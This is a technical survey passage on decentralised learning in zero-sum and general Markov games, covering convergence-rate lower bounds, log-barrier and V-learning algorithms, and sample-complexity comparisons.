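The same 1/ε⁸ bound applies when the opponent never changes its policy and the player only has to find a good reply. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that the bound is not tight in this case, because the player faces a single-agent problem, and that a separate proof could give a sharper result. They also think the bounds for two learners are unlikely to be optimal.

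## Learning zero-sum games from one's own payoffs: the best possible rate

Other algorithms improve on the 1/ε⁸ bounds for best-response learning, and researchers have found the best exponent for one-state games. In those games, when the players cannot see each other's actions, the policies they actually play need about 1/ε⁴ rounds to come within ε of equilibrium, while averages of past policies need only about 1/ε². In October 2026 an algorithm reached 1/ε⁴ in Markov games too, under a strong assumption about how often every state is visited.

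### Averages settle while play cycles

Two players who each keep their regret small can find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game without ever playing it. Write M(x, y) for robot 1's expected reward when the robots use policies x and y, so that robot 2's is −M(x, y). Over T rounds, their regrets are

R₁ = max_x Σ M(x, y_t) − Σ M(x_t, y_t) and R₂ = Σ M(x_t, y_t) − min_y Σ M(x_t, y).

Adding the two regrets cancels the rewards the robots actually received. Because M is linear in each policy, the sum equals T times the Nash gap of the two average policies. If each regret grows as √T, the gap falls as 1/√T. Each robot averages its own policies, so the robots need no common random draw, unlike learners who use low regret to reach a CCE.

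The policies played in each round may not approach an equilibrium even when their averages do. Suppose robot 1 earns 1 if the actions match and robot 2 earns 1 if they differ, and the robots repeat the cycle (A, A), (A, B), (B, B), (B, A). After each full cycle, each robot has won two of the four rounds. Either fixed action would also have won two, so both regrets are zero. Both average policies are an even mixture of A and B, which is the equilibrium. Yet in every round the losing robot could have gained 1 by switching its action.

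*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, by Cai, Luo and colleagues, cites proofs that cycling is inevitable for follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of regret-minimising algorithms that includes the widely used exponential weights. It also cites a proof that certain algorithms with the best possible regret do not converge in the last iterate.

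Averaging also has practical drawbacks. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that there is no obvious way to average policies represented by neural networks. As noted earlier, the argument for averaging also fails in games with several states. A robot that must perform well while it learns gains little from a good average policy.

### Good play by one robot hides the game from the other

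Fiegel and colleagues used a family of games with one state and two actions per player to prove that last-iterate convergence requires more samples. In each round, robot 1 pays robot 2 either 1 or nothing, and the table gives the probability that it pays 1. Robot 1 does not know the number x, which lies between −1/12 and 1/12.

| | Robot 2 plays A | Robot 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 plays A | 2/3 − x | 1/3 + x |
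| Robot 1 plays B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In equilibrium, robot 2 plays A half the time, whatever x is, and robot 1 plays A with probability 1/(2 − 6x), which is 0.59 for x = 0.05 and 0.43 for x = −0.05. Robot 1 therefore has to learn the sign of x. If it gets the sign wrong, robot 2 can gain at least |x|/2 by deviating.

Now suppose robot 2 plays A with probability 1/2 + y. Robot 1 then pays with probability

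1/2 + y/3 − 2xy after playing A, and 1/2 − y/3 after playing B.

The unknown x affects the chance of a payment only after A, where it is multiplied by y. If robot 2 plays its equilibrium policy exactly, y is zero, so robot 1 pays with probability 1/2 after either action and learns nothing about x however long it plays. With y = 0.5, the chance of a payment after A differs by 0.1 between x = 0.05 and x = −0.05. With y = 0.01, it differs by 0.002, so telling the two cases apart takes 2,500 times as many rounds.

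The proof turns this into a count of information:

1. Telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by s takes about 1/s² tosses, so one toss supplies information proportional to s². Comparing x with 0, the difference is 2xy. The proof bounds the information from one round by 24x²y².
2. In the game with x = 0, a lean of y creates a Nash gap of at least |y|/3. If the learners guarantee a gap of at most f_t at round t, then |y_t| is at most 3f_t, and the round supplies at most 216x²f_t².
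3. Let the guarantee be f_t = t^(−a). Adding up t^(−2a) over T rounds gives roughly T^(1−2a), so the total information is of order x²T^(1−2a).
4. If |x| is below about T^(−(1/2−a)), this total is too small to reveal the sign of x. Robot 1 then gets the sign wrong with constant probability, which leaves a gap of order T^(−(1/2−a)).
5. The guarantee promised a gap of T^(−a). The two are compatible only if a ≤ 1/2 − a, so a can be at most 1/4.

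At a = 1/4, the terms t^(−1/2) sum to about 2√T. In 10⁸ rounds, robot 1 therefore learns about as much as it would in 20,000 rounds against an opponent with a large, constant lean.

The exponent depends on how the gap is measured. The value 1/4 applies to the root-mean-square gap, which gives heavy weight to rare large errors. For the expected gap, the same argument gives T^(−1/3), because robot 2 may then occasionally stray far from equilibrium, and those rounds are very informative. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the best rates as t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability.

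Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 therefore takes about 10⁴ rounds for average policies and 10⁸ for the policies in play. These figures show only how the number of rounds scales. The constant in the lower bound is 1/236, so the theorem doesn't restrict the number of rounds needed for a gap of 0.01, only for gaps below about 0.004.

### What the lower bound assumes

The theorem assumes that neither robot observes robot 2's sampled actions. Robot 1 does not see them in any decentralised setting, but here robot 2's own policy cannot depend on them either. Both policies can use only robot 1's actions, the payments and some random numbers fixed in advance. Fiegel and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because robot 2's equilibrium policy is the same in every game of the family, so robot 2 has nothing to learn.

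The assumption still leaves a loophole, because a real robot 2 knows what it played. The robots could agree on a code beforehand. While robot 1 holds a known policy, robot 2 could work out x from its own payments, then signal the answer by leaning towards A or B. A lean of y shifts robot 1's payments by y/3, which is far easier to detect than the shift of 2xy that carries information about x directly. Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that players can pass bits through artificial choices of policy, and that this is hard to exclude mathematically. The theorem is therefore convincing for learners that only respond to their payoffs, but it does not cover covert signalling.

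If robot 1 could see robot 2's actions, it could sort its payments by column. The frequency in the cell (A, A) is 2/3 − x regardless of the lean, so each visit would give information proportional to x², and the limit would fall to T^(−1/2). Fiegel and colleagues noted that observing the actions would allow this rate, provided the players try every action in a non-negligible share of rounds.

Hait and colleagues proved that the rate is attainable in every round with high probability. Estimating how exploitable a pair of actions is requires playing other pairs, which may be bad, and mixing the best current estimate with uniform exploration gives only t^(−1/4). Their algorithm instead re-solves an estimated game at intervals that double in length, with a penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang,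 2026) then reduced the number of rounds needed to reach a gap of ε from d⁴/ε² to d/ε² for d actions per player, which is optimal up to logarithms. For ten actions and a gap of 0.01, that is 10⁵ rounds instead of 10⁸. These players observe their opponent's actions, whereas a decentralised learner sees only its own payoffs.

### Algorithms that reach the bound

Fiegel and colleagues matched their lower bound with an algorithm that switches between learning and playing well. It uses EXP3-IX, a version of exponential weights that learns only from the payoff of the chosen action and whose average policy converges at the 1/√T rate. At round t, both players explore with probability t^(−1/2), playing one round of EXP3-IX and updating it. Otherwise they play the current average policies from EXP3-IX.

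At round t the robots explore with probability t^(−1/2), which is 1 in 10,000 at round 10⁸. An exploration round can have a gap as large as 1, so exploration adds up to t^(−1/4) to the root-mean-square gap. By round t the robots have explored about 2√t times, which makes the average policies also accurate to about t^(−1/4).

The robots have to explore in the same rounds, so they share one random number between 0 and 1, drawn before play starts. Each robot adds it to the running sum of exploration probabilities and explores whenever the total passes a whole number. The stricter definition of decentralisation by Yorulmaz and colleagues excludes this implicit coordination. The lower bound allows shared random numbers, so the two results do not conflict. The robots still have to compute averages, and Fiegel and colleagues themselves consider the method impractical.

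Their alternative, regularised EXP3, needs neither a shared random number nor averaging. At each step it pulls both policies slightly towards uniform play, with a strength τ proportional to T^(−1/4). This stops the cycling but shifts the point where the policies settle by an amount proportional to τ. Since τ depends on T, the players must fix the length of the run in advance. In a run planned for 10⁸ rounds, the guarantee after 10⁶ rounds is about 0.1, whereas a method that achieved the full rate at every round would give 0.03. Restarting with increasingly long runs removes the need to fix the length in advance, but their way of restarting again requires a shared random number.

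The theorems have explicit constants, so one can compare the counts for two actions each and a root-mean-square gap of 0.01:

| Policy with the guarantee | Rounds, ignoring constants | Rounds from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy of EXP3-IX | 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Last policy of regularised EXP3 | 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Policy in play when exploring in shared rounds | 10⁸ | 7 × 10²² |

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed the need for both the shared number and the fixed horizon. Their last-iterate convergence rate of order t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, holds with high probability at every round.

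The main change is in how the update handles rare actions. A player that sees only its own payoff estimates an action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action, so a loss of 1 from an action with probability 0.001 gives an estimate of 1,000. These methods use mirror descent, which moves a policy against the estimated loss while penalising distance from the current policy. With the entropy-based distance of exponential weights, the squared size of the estimate, in the units relevant to the update, can reach 1/0.001 = 1,000. With the distance derived from the log-barrier, −Σ log π(a), it never exceeds 1, however rare the action. Large estimates therefore cannot badly distort the policies, even in an unlucky run.

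The proof follows a single number U, roughly the squared size of the players' regularised gradients at their current policies. The step size falls as t^(−3/4) and the regularisation as t^(−1/4). Their product gives a shrinkage of 1/t per round, and the squared step size gives the noise:

U_(t+1) ≤ (1 − 1/t)U_t + (a term of order t^(−3/2)).

U therefore falls as t^(−1/2), and the gap, which scales with the square root of U, falls as t^(−1/4). U is a Lyapunov function whose definition does not involve the equilibrium of the regularised game, which would move whenever the regularisation changed.

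The paper does not work out how the constants depend on the number of actions, d. Zhang traced the proof and obtained a bound of d⁸/ε⁴ rounds. An earlier method by Cai and colleagues from 2025, in which players play running averages of hidden policies, needs d/ε⁵ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer bound is smaller only when ε is below 1/d⁷, which is about 0.008 for two actions and 10^(−7) for ten. So in games with many actions, the method with the optimal exponent does not yet have the best bound at practical accuracies.

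### From one state to many

In a Markov game, players must learn the value of future states while their policies change, and a single trajectory visits some states far more often than others.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent...*, gave what they described as the first finite-time last-iterate guarantee for two players with symmetric roles. In every state, each player takes a gradient step and then a second step with the same gradient, which reduces the cycling. A slowly changing estimate of each state's value keeps the target steady. Their bound translates into a gap of t^(−1/8).

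Both players must hold their policies fixed for batches of equal length, and that length depends on how long the game takes to reach its states. The constants are also enormous. For two states and γ = 0.9, the theorem caps the step size at about 2 × 10^(−7). The number of steps grows with the seventh power of the inverse of the step size, which alone contributes a factor of 4 × 10⁴⁶.

Cai, Luo and colleagues removed the batches and the need for prior knowledge. Their players update after every step, and the gap falls as t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any ν > 0. A smaller ν improves the exponent but increases the constant, which contains 1/(1 − γ) to the power 2 + 1/ν. For γ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.01, the factors in γ and the gap alone give at least 10⁴⁹ steps for every ν.

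Zhang (2026) reached a rate of t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in the same setting in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. With the same factors, this rate gives about 10¹⁷ steps.

| Result | Game | Gap after t steps | Steps for a gap of 0.01, ignoring all other factors | Needed beyond own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, Luo and colleagues | One state | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ | Nothing |
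| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | One state | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ | Nothing |
| Wei and colleagues | Markov | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ | Common batches, knowledge of hitting times |
| Cai, Luo and colleagues | Markov | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | Over 10¹⁸ | Nothing |
| Zhang | Markov | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ | Common starting values |

### How Zhang's algorithm keeps its targets still

Given an estimate w(s′) of the value of every state, the decision in state s becomes a one-state game with payoff r + γw(s′), as in Shapley's value iteration. Zhang rescales these payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The Nash gap of the whole game is then at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the sum of the largest gap in any of the one-state games and the largest difference between w(s) and the value of the game at s.

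The algorithm of Cai, Luo and colleagues uses one value estimate both to average noisy samples, which should happen quickly, and to define the games that the policies are learning, which should change slowly. Zhang uses two separate estimates. A running average z(s) follows the observed payoffs at state s, while w(s) defines the games and moves only occasionally towards z(s).

The algorithm updates w only at the end of each **cover**, a stretch of the trajectory that ends once it includes at least one transition from every state. If the belt runs for 30 steps and then stops, the cover ends only after the first step from the stopped state. Because w stays fixed within a cover, even a rarely visited state gets at least one policy update before its game changes. The update moves w(s) a small fraction β of the way to z(s), with the difference between them capped at τ, the current temperature.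 No game can therefore change faster than the policies can follow, however wrong the values are.

In every state the policies follow the log-barrier update, with a minimum probability for each action. The gap is proportional to the temperature τ, which sets the strength of the regularisation, so τ has to fall. On a fixed schedule, τ could fall too fast for the value estimates to keep up. Zhang's schedule is adaptive. After each cover, τ shrinks by a smaller proportion when the largest difference between z and w exceeds τ, so the regularisation relaxes more slowly when the value estimates lag behind.

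The exponent 1/4 comes from a chain of step sizes. When τ is small:

- The average z moves at a rate proportional to τ², because its random error is the square root of its rate and must not exceed about τ.
- The policies move at a rate of τ³, slowly enough for z to track the payoffs they generate.
- The values w move at a rate of τ⁴, slowly enough for the policies to track the changing games.

The temperature τ falls by a proportion of order τ⁴ per cover, so halving it takes about 1/τ⁴ covers. The gap is proportional to τ, so it falls as t^(−1/4). This is timescale separation, with z changing fastest, then the policies, then the games. The proof bounds how far z lags behind the policies' payoffs and how far the policies lag behind the games.

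Both players see the same states, and each can recover the common reward from its own payoff, since one receives r and the other −r. If they start from the same values, they compute identical z, w and τ and end their covers together. This removes the mismatch between the players' value estimates that made the proofs of Sayin and colleagues and of Chen, Zhang and colleagues difficult. However, the players must share starting values and constants, which is a mild form of implicit coordination. They must also see exactly the same reward, so the theorem does not cover players who each receive their own noisy reading of it.

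Zhang also proves that a player using the algorithm against any opponent whose policy converges will asymptotically approach the best reply to the limiting policy.

### The hitting-time assumption and the size of the bound

The results for Markov games by Wei and colleagues, Cai, Luo and colleagues and Zhang all assume that, under every pair of fixed policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some finite number L. In the conveyor game, the belt starts or stops with probability at least 0.1 at every step whatever the robots do, so L = 10.

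Requiring this for every pair is restrictive, because the game has to reach all its states even when the players try to avoid some of them. If the belt never ran after both robots played B, two robots that always played B would keep it stopped for ever, and L would be infinite. The grid world of Gao and colleagues also violates the assumption, because its corner cell has no way out. So does chess, even if a new game starts after each one ends, since two players with fixed habits never see most positions. The assumption largely removes the problem of exploring states and leaves the players to explore only their actions.

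For games that violate it, Cai, Luo and colleagues prove a weaker property, path convergence, at a rate of t^(−1/10). Path convergence bounds the average gap at the states the players visit, with future play evaluated as if both players followed an equilibrium from the next state on. The policies in unvisited states may remain poor, and an opponent who steered the game there could exploit them.

For A and B actions, Zhang's theorem gives a number of steps of order

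(A + B)⁴(L + 1) / ((1 − γ)⁹ε⁴),

apart from constants and logarithms. The number of states enters only through L and the logarithms, but L is always at least the number of states minus one.

The bound grows with the ninth power of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), compared with the fourth power for a single Q-learner in a fixed environment. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 can therefore multiply it by a billion. Eight of the nine powers arise because the bound contains the fourth power of the inverse gap, and converting errors in the one-state games into a gap for the whole game adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The ninth comes from lowering the temperature more slowly so that the values can keep up. A sharper bound in the proof reduces the power to about five when the game reaches all its states well within the effective horizon, because the values of different states are then close together and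 the algorithm adapts to their spread.

In the zero-sum conveyor game with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, ignoring logarithms. The proof raises the logarithms to the power 7/2, and including them with a failure probability of 5 per cent increases the count to about 5 × 10²³. Both figures omit the theorem's unspecified constant. In the same game, the bound of Chen, Zhang and colleagues is around 10³⁵ steps for a single round of value iteration.

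### Whether the lower bound carries over

The one-state result implies that t^(−1/4) is optimal for Markov games, though Zhang does not discuss this. A one-state game is a Markov game with L = 0, so it satisfies the hitting-time assumption, and discounting only multiplies its payoffs by 1/(1 − γ). An algorithm that guaranteed a faster rate in all Markov games covered by the assumption would also guarantee it in the two-action games of Fiegel and colleagues, which their theorem rules out. The caveat about robot 2's own actions also applies here.

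The argument determines only the best possible exponent of t. The hard games have a single state and two actions per player, so they do not show whether the ninth power of the horizon, the factor L + 1 or the fourth power of the number of actions is necessary.

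## V-learning and the polynomial bounds for correlated equilibria

The convergence results so far rely on special structure, such as opposed rewards, a potential function or separate state chains. Without it, agents can still reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) with a polynomial number of samples. In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) proved that about H⁵SA/ε² episodes suffice for an ε-approximate CCE in any finite Markov game, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the largest number of actions available to any agent. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. However, the agents have to replay a random mixture of their old policies instead of playing their latest ones.

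### Low regret gives a CCE in a one-shot game

The classical link between low regret and a CCE in games with one state follows from a short calculation. In round t of T, agent i uses policy π_i^t and expects a reward of u_i(π^t), where π^t is the joint policy. Its regret is

R_i = max_a Σ_t u_i(a, π₋ᵢ^t) − Σ_t u_i(π^t).

If the agents then use a shared random number to pick a past round and replay it, agent i's expected payoff is the average of u_i(π^t) over the T rounds. If agent i instead commits in advance to action a while the others still replay the chosen round, its expected payoff is the average of u_i(a, π₋ᵢ^t). The best commitment gains R_i/T, so the replay is an approximate CCE whose error is the largest regret per round among the agents.

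An agent that sees only its own payoffs can use an adversarial bandit algorithm, such as the EXP3-IX algorithm of the previous section. With A actions, the agent's regret over T rounds is at most about √(AT), whatever the other agents do. If every agent uses such an algorithm, about A/ε² rounds are enough for a CCE of accuracy ε. The number of agents affects this bound only through logarithmic factors.

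A CCE can be a weak form of stability. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors use a shared random number to show the same symbol every time, each symbol a third of the time, so that every round is a tie. This is a CCE, because a player who commits in advance to any one symbol wins, ties and loses equally often and so gains nothing. But a player who has just drawn rock knows that the opponent will also show rock, and would win by showing paper. A correlated equilibrium (CE) rules this out. It requires that no agent can gain by changing its action after seeing which one it has drawn.

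### Learning a separate policy for each state and step

With several states, an agent could treat each complete policy as one action of a one-shot game, but the bandit bound would then grow with the number of policies. In the conveyor game with ten-step episodes, a robot chooses between two actions in each of two states at each step, so it has 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies.

V-learning gives each agent a separate bandit problem for every state and step, which in this example means 20 problems with two actions each. For every state s and step h, an agent keeps a policy, a count of visits and an estimate V_h(s) of its total reward from that step to the end of the episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V_h(s) starts at its largest possible value, H + 1 − h. On its t-th visit to state s at step h, the agent does the following:

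1. It draws an action from its policy for (s, h), receives a reward r and sees the next state s′.
2. It moves its value estimate towards the new observation, V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t)V_h(s) + α_t[r + V_(h+1)(s′) + β_t], and caps the value it uses at H + 1 − h.
3. It gives the bandit algorithm for (s, h) the loss [H − r − V_(h+1)(s′)]/H for the action it took, and the algorithm updates the policy.

V-learning keeps one value per state and uses a bandit algorithm to choose actions, whereas Q-learning keeps a value for every action and picks the best one.

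The bonus β_t, which is proportional to √(H³A/t), is designed to keep the estimate too high. A state that the agents have rarely visited looks valuable, so actions that lead there have low losses and the agents explore it. This exploration replaces the coverage assumptions of the earlier bounds. V-learning's bound contains no mismatch coefficient, hitting time or share of the rarest state, and it holds even if some states are unreachable. These terms are unnecessary because the gain from deviating is measured only from the start of the episode, so a bad policy in a state that the agents and a deviator can hardly ever reach adds almost nothing to that gain.

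### Why recent visits count more

The learning rate is α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t), so after t visits the first i have a total weight of about (i/t)^(H+1) in the estimate. With H = 10, the older half of the visits has about 0.05 per cent of the weight and the latest tenth has about 69 per cent.

Old observations should get less weight because they used an old estimate of the next step's value. An error in V_(h+1) enters V_h and then the value estimate at every earlier step. With these weights, one error in V_(h+1) has a total influence of 1 + 1/H on all later estimates of V_h, so over H steps the errors grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than 2.72. With an ordinary average, an early error would have a weight of 1/t in the t-th estimate. Those weights add up to about 14 over a million episodes, so the bound on the error could grow by a factor of more than 10¹¹ over ten steps.

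### Replaying the past

To execute the output policy after K episodes, the agents first draw one episode k at random. At each step, they find the episodes before k in which they reached the current state at that step, draw one with the weights above, and play their policies from that episode. The drawn episode becomes k for the next step.

For example, the robots might draw episode 800 of 1,000 and find the belt stopped at step 1. They draw an earlier visit to that state at step 1, say in episode 770, and each plays its step-1 policy from that episode. If the belt then runs, they draw a visit to the running state at step 2 from before episode 770, say in episode 741, and each plays its step-2 policy from episode 741.

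This chain matches the way the agents computed their values. The estimate V_1 is an average over past episodes of a reward plus V_2, and each V_2 was an average over still earlier episodes. All the agents see the same states, so they have the same counts. If they receive a common random seed before execution, they draw the same episodes without further messages. They need no shared randomness while they learn.

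### Why non-stationarity does not break the proof

The losses at a given state and step change as the other agents change their policies there and as the agent updates its own estimates of later values. The bandit algorithm's regret guarantee still applies because it holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing the agent's past actions. The proof therefore does not need the other agents to be nearly fixed, and it uses neither a limit nor timescale separation.

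Old data also stay useful in V-learning. In the opening example of non-stationarity, robot 1 chose the wrong action because half its data described a policy that robot 2 had abandoned. A robot running V-learning also has data about abandoned policies, but the algorithm's output replays those policies with the same weights, so the data describe the partner the robot will face.

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode to show that V_h(s) is at least the value of the best reply to the others' replayed policies. At step H nothing follows, so the loss depends only on the immediate reward. The bandit guarantee bounds how much any fixed action would have gained, and the bonus covers that amount plus the sampling noise. At each earlier step h, the agent's observations include V_(h+1), which is already high enough by the previous stage of the argument, so the same reasoning applies.

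A deviating agent might infer from the others' earlier actions which episode they are replaying, which complicates this argument. Jin and colleagues therefore compare against a stronger deviator, who learns after each step which episode the others have just replayed. The estimate V_(h+1) is an upper bound on the value even that deviator can achieve, so it also holds for one who has to guess.

The proof also defines a second estimate that subtracts the bonuses instead of adding them, and shows that it is never above the true value of the replay. The agents do not compute this second estimate. The gain from deviating is at most the difference between the two estimates. That difference at step h is at most a weighted average of the differences at step h + 1, plus twice the bonus. Each bonus shrinks with the number of visits, so summing these bounds gives an explicit rate.

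### What each factor in the bound pays for

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the conveyor game with H = 10 and ε = 0.1 has the following factors.

| Factor | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H² | Total rewards can be as large as H | 100 |
| H | The weights rely mostly on the latest 1/H of the data | 10 |
| H² | Errors add up over H steps | 100 |
| S | Each state needs its own data | 2 |
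| A | An agent sees the loss only of the action it took | 2 |
| 1/ε² | Averaging noisy samples | 100 |

The product is 4 × 10⁷ episodes, or 4 × 10⁸ steps. Even with one agent, any algorithm needs at least about H³SA/ε² episodes in the worst case, and Q-learning needs H⁴SA/ε². Jin and colleagues attribute one of V-learning's two extra factors of H to the learning rate, which is the same as in Q-learning, and suggest that a regret bound that adapts to the size of the losses could remove the other.

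V-learning's bound is smaller than the centralised bound when there are many agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions, while A is 5. The best centralised bound that Jin and colleagues cite is H⁴S²/ε² times the number of joint actions. With two states, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 × 10¹³ episodes, compared with 10⁸ for V-learning. But for two robots with two actions each and the same S, H and ε, the centralised bound is smaller, at 1.6 × 10⁷ episodes compared with 4 × 10⁷ for V-learning.

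V-learning avoids dependence on the number of joint actions because it never estimates the value of each one. Its output needs no table of joint actions either, since each agent stores only its own past policies and the shared random seed correlates their actions. These stored policies still take up more memory as the run gets longer. In the conveyor game, Jin and colleagues' formula gives 1.6 billion stored numbers per robot after 4 × 10⁷ episodes.

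To reach a CE instead of a CCE, the agents need a bandit algorithm with low swap regret. Swap regret compares an agent's reward with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. The number of episodes needed then grows with A² instead of A.

In two-player zero-sum games, the same algorithm reaches a Nash equilibrium in the same number of episodes, and the players can draw their past episodes separately. In the rock-paper-scissors example, separate draws would make each player's symbol random and independent of the other's, which is the Nash equilibrium. The 1/ε² episode count does not conflict with the 1/ε⁴ limit of the previous section, because that limit applies to the policies players use while learning.

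### What V-learning gives up

Like the bounds for potential games, the guarantee covers stability but not the size of the rewards, so always playing B in the conveyor game would satisfy it.

The guarantee also does not cover the policies that the agents play while learning. In episode k, the other agents use their episode-k policies at every step, but the values an agent learns from correspond to replays of earlier episodes. Low regret in each bandit problem therefore does not imply low regret over the episodes as played. Computational hardness results, such as those in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023), also limit what any efficient algorithm could guarantee.

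The output policy is also awkward to use because it is not Markov. An agent's action depends on the current state and step, but also on which episodes the agents drew at earlier steps. In zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues obtain a Markov policy by never letting a value estimate rise. Each player then averages its past policies up to the point where the other player's estimate last fell, so the players have to exchange the times of these falls after learning.

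### SPoCMAR: a Markov policy at a higher price

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, showed how to learn a Markov CCE with a number of samples that does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Their algorithm, SPoCMAR, learns the steps of the episode in reverse order. When the agents learn step h, they have already fixed their policies for all later steps, so the values they use match the policies they will follow.

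The difficulty is that agents who are learning step h first have to reach the relevant states. SPoCMAR therefore builds a policy cover, a collection of old joint policies that between them reach every state that matters. It works in stages:

1. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, the agents follow each cover policy for the first h − 1 steps and then let their bandit algorithms choose at step h. They also do this with a policy that acts uniformly at random. They run K episodes for each policy.
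2. The new policy for state s at step h is a random pick from the joint actions that the agents played there during the stage. Its value is the average of the reward plus the value of the next state. If the cover does not yet reach a state at some step, the agents assign it the largest possible value.
3. The agents run the complete new policy and count how often it reaches each state at each step. If it reaches a new combination of state and step with probability at least p, they add it to the cover and start another stage. Otherwise they stop and output it.

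The number of episodes is of order H¹⁰S³A/ε³. Each stage adds at least one of the HS combinations, so there are at most HS + 1 stages. Each stage covers H steps with up to S + 1 policies per step, so there are up to about H²S² policies, each run for K episodes. The agents may ignore up to HS combinations, each with probability below p and worth at most H, so p has to be about ε/(H²S) to keep the total loss below ε. A state that the agents reach with probability p supplies on average one sample in every 1/p episodes, which accounts for the remaining power of S and the third power of 1/ε.

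For the conveyor game with H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, four million times as many as V-learning.

SPoCMAR also needs more coordination than V-learning, which needs a common seed only after learning. To replay a recorded joint action, SPoCMAR's agents must all pick the same past visit, so they coordinate implicitly during learning, using shared random bits at up to H steps of every episode. Otherwise they use only their own data.

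SPoCMAR's output policy may act differently in the same state at different steps. A stationary policy, which ignores the step, would be simpler, but Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that computing even an approximate stationary Markov CCE that holds from every state is PPAD-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness to games where only one of two players affects the transitions.

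### Games where only the total matters

In an aggregative game, an agent's reward depends on its own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as their sum. For example, a household's electricity price may depend on total demand. Two papers from 2026 adapt V-learning to such games, and both keep the bound of H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) uses a stage-based form of V-learning. A stage is a block of visits to a state at a given step. Agents update the state's value only at the end of a stage, then restart their bandit algorithm. Each stage can be up to 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before, so an estimate again relies on roughly the latest 1/H of the data. When the aggregate fluctuates more, the next stage is longer.

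The paper describes its agents as fully decentralised, but the algorithm uses the aggregate after every step to set the stage lengths. An agent's reward does not in general reveal the aggregate, so these agents need one more signal than a decentralised learner has. In a two-step fishing game with two agents, the policies in play settled at a reward of about 19.2 to 19.5 per agent. The theorem covers only the replayed mixture, not those policies.

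*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) specifies what information each agent has. Each agent knows its own reward function and observes the aggregate after each step, so it can calculate the immediate reward that each of its actions would have earned. But it cannot tell which state would have come next if it had acted differently, so it learns about future rewards only from the action it took. This is why the overall bound still contains A.

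The theorem tightens the bound on an agent's possible gain within one stage, but the guaranteed improvement is small. With three actions and five steps left, the bound without aggregates is at most about 52, in units that shrink as the stage gets longer, and the theorem guarantees a reduction of at least 1.3. The factor of √A disappears from the stage bound only if the agent can also predict future values accurately.

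Their experiment simulated ten households with solar panels and a shared battery over five periods. Each household chose among three consumption levels and could work out total demand from the price. After 20,000 episodes, the largest gain from deviating was 0.332 for the policies in play, compared with 0.364 for stage-based V-learning without the aggregate. The total reward on this scale is at most 5. For the replayed mixture, which the theorem covers, the largest gain was 0.138. With 39 states, the formula H⁵SA/ε² gives about 19 million episodes for an accuracy of 0.138, roughly a thousand times the number used. A deep Q-learning method earned more reward per household (14.6 against 12.9), but its agents could gain 0.81 by deviating.

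### Lowering the power of H

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached the best possible power of H for two-player zero-sum games. Their bound is H⁴SA₁A₂/ε² steps, or H³SA₁A₂/ε² episodes, where A₁ and A₂ are the two players' numbers of actions. The method outputs a Markov policy for each player and doesn't need to store past policies. However, it keeps Q-values for joint actions, so it needs both players' actions, and the bound for its extension to more players grows with the number of joint actions.

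| Result | Game and target | Episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms | Needed beyond own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Any game, CCE | H⁵SA/ε² | Shared seed for execution |
| Jin and colleagues | Any game, CE | H⁵SA²/ε² | Shared seed for execution |
| Jin and colleagues | Zero-sum, Nash equilibrium | H⁵SA/ε² | Nothing |
| Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang | Any game, Markov CCE | H¹⁰S³A/ε³ | Shared random bits for learning and execution |
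| Huang and colleagues | Aggregative, CCE | H⁵SA/ε² | Aggregate, shared seed for execution |
| Mu and colleagues | Aggregative, CCE | H⁵SA/ε² | Aggregate, own reward function, shared seed for execution |
| Li, Jiao and colleagues | Zero-sum, Nash equilibrium | H³SA₁A₂/ε² | The other player's actions |

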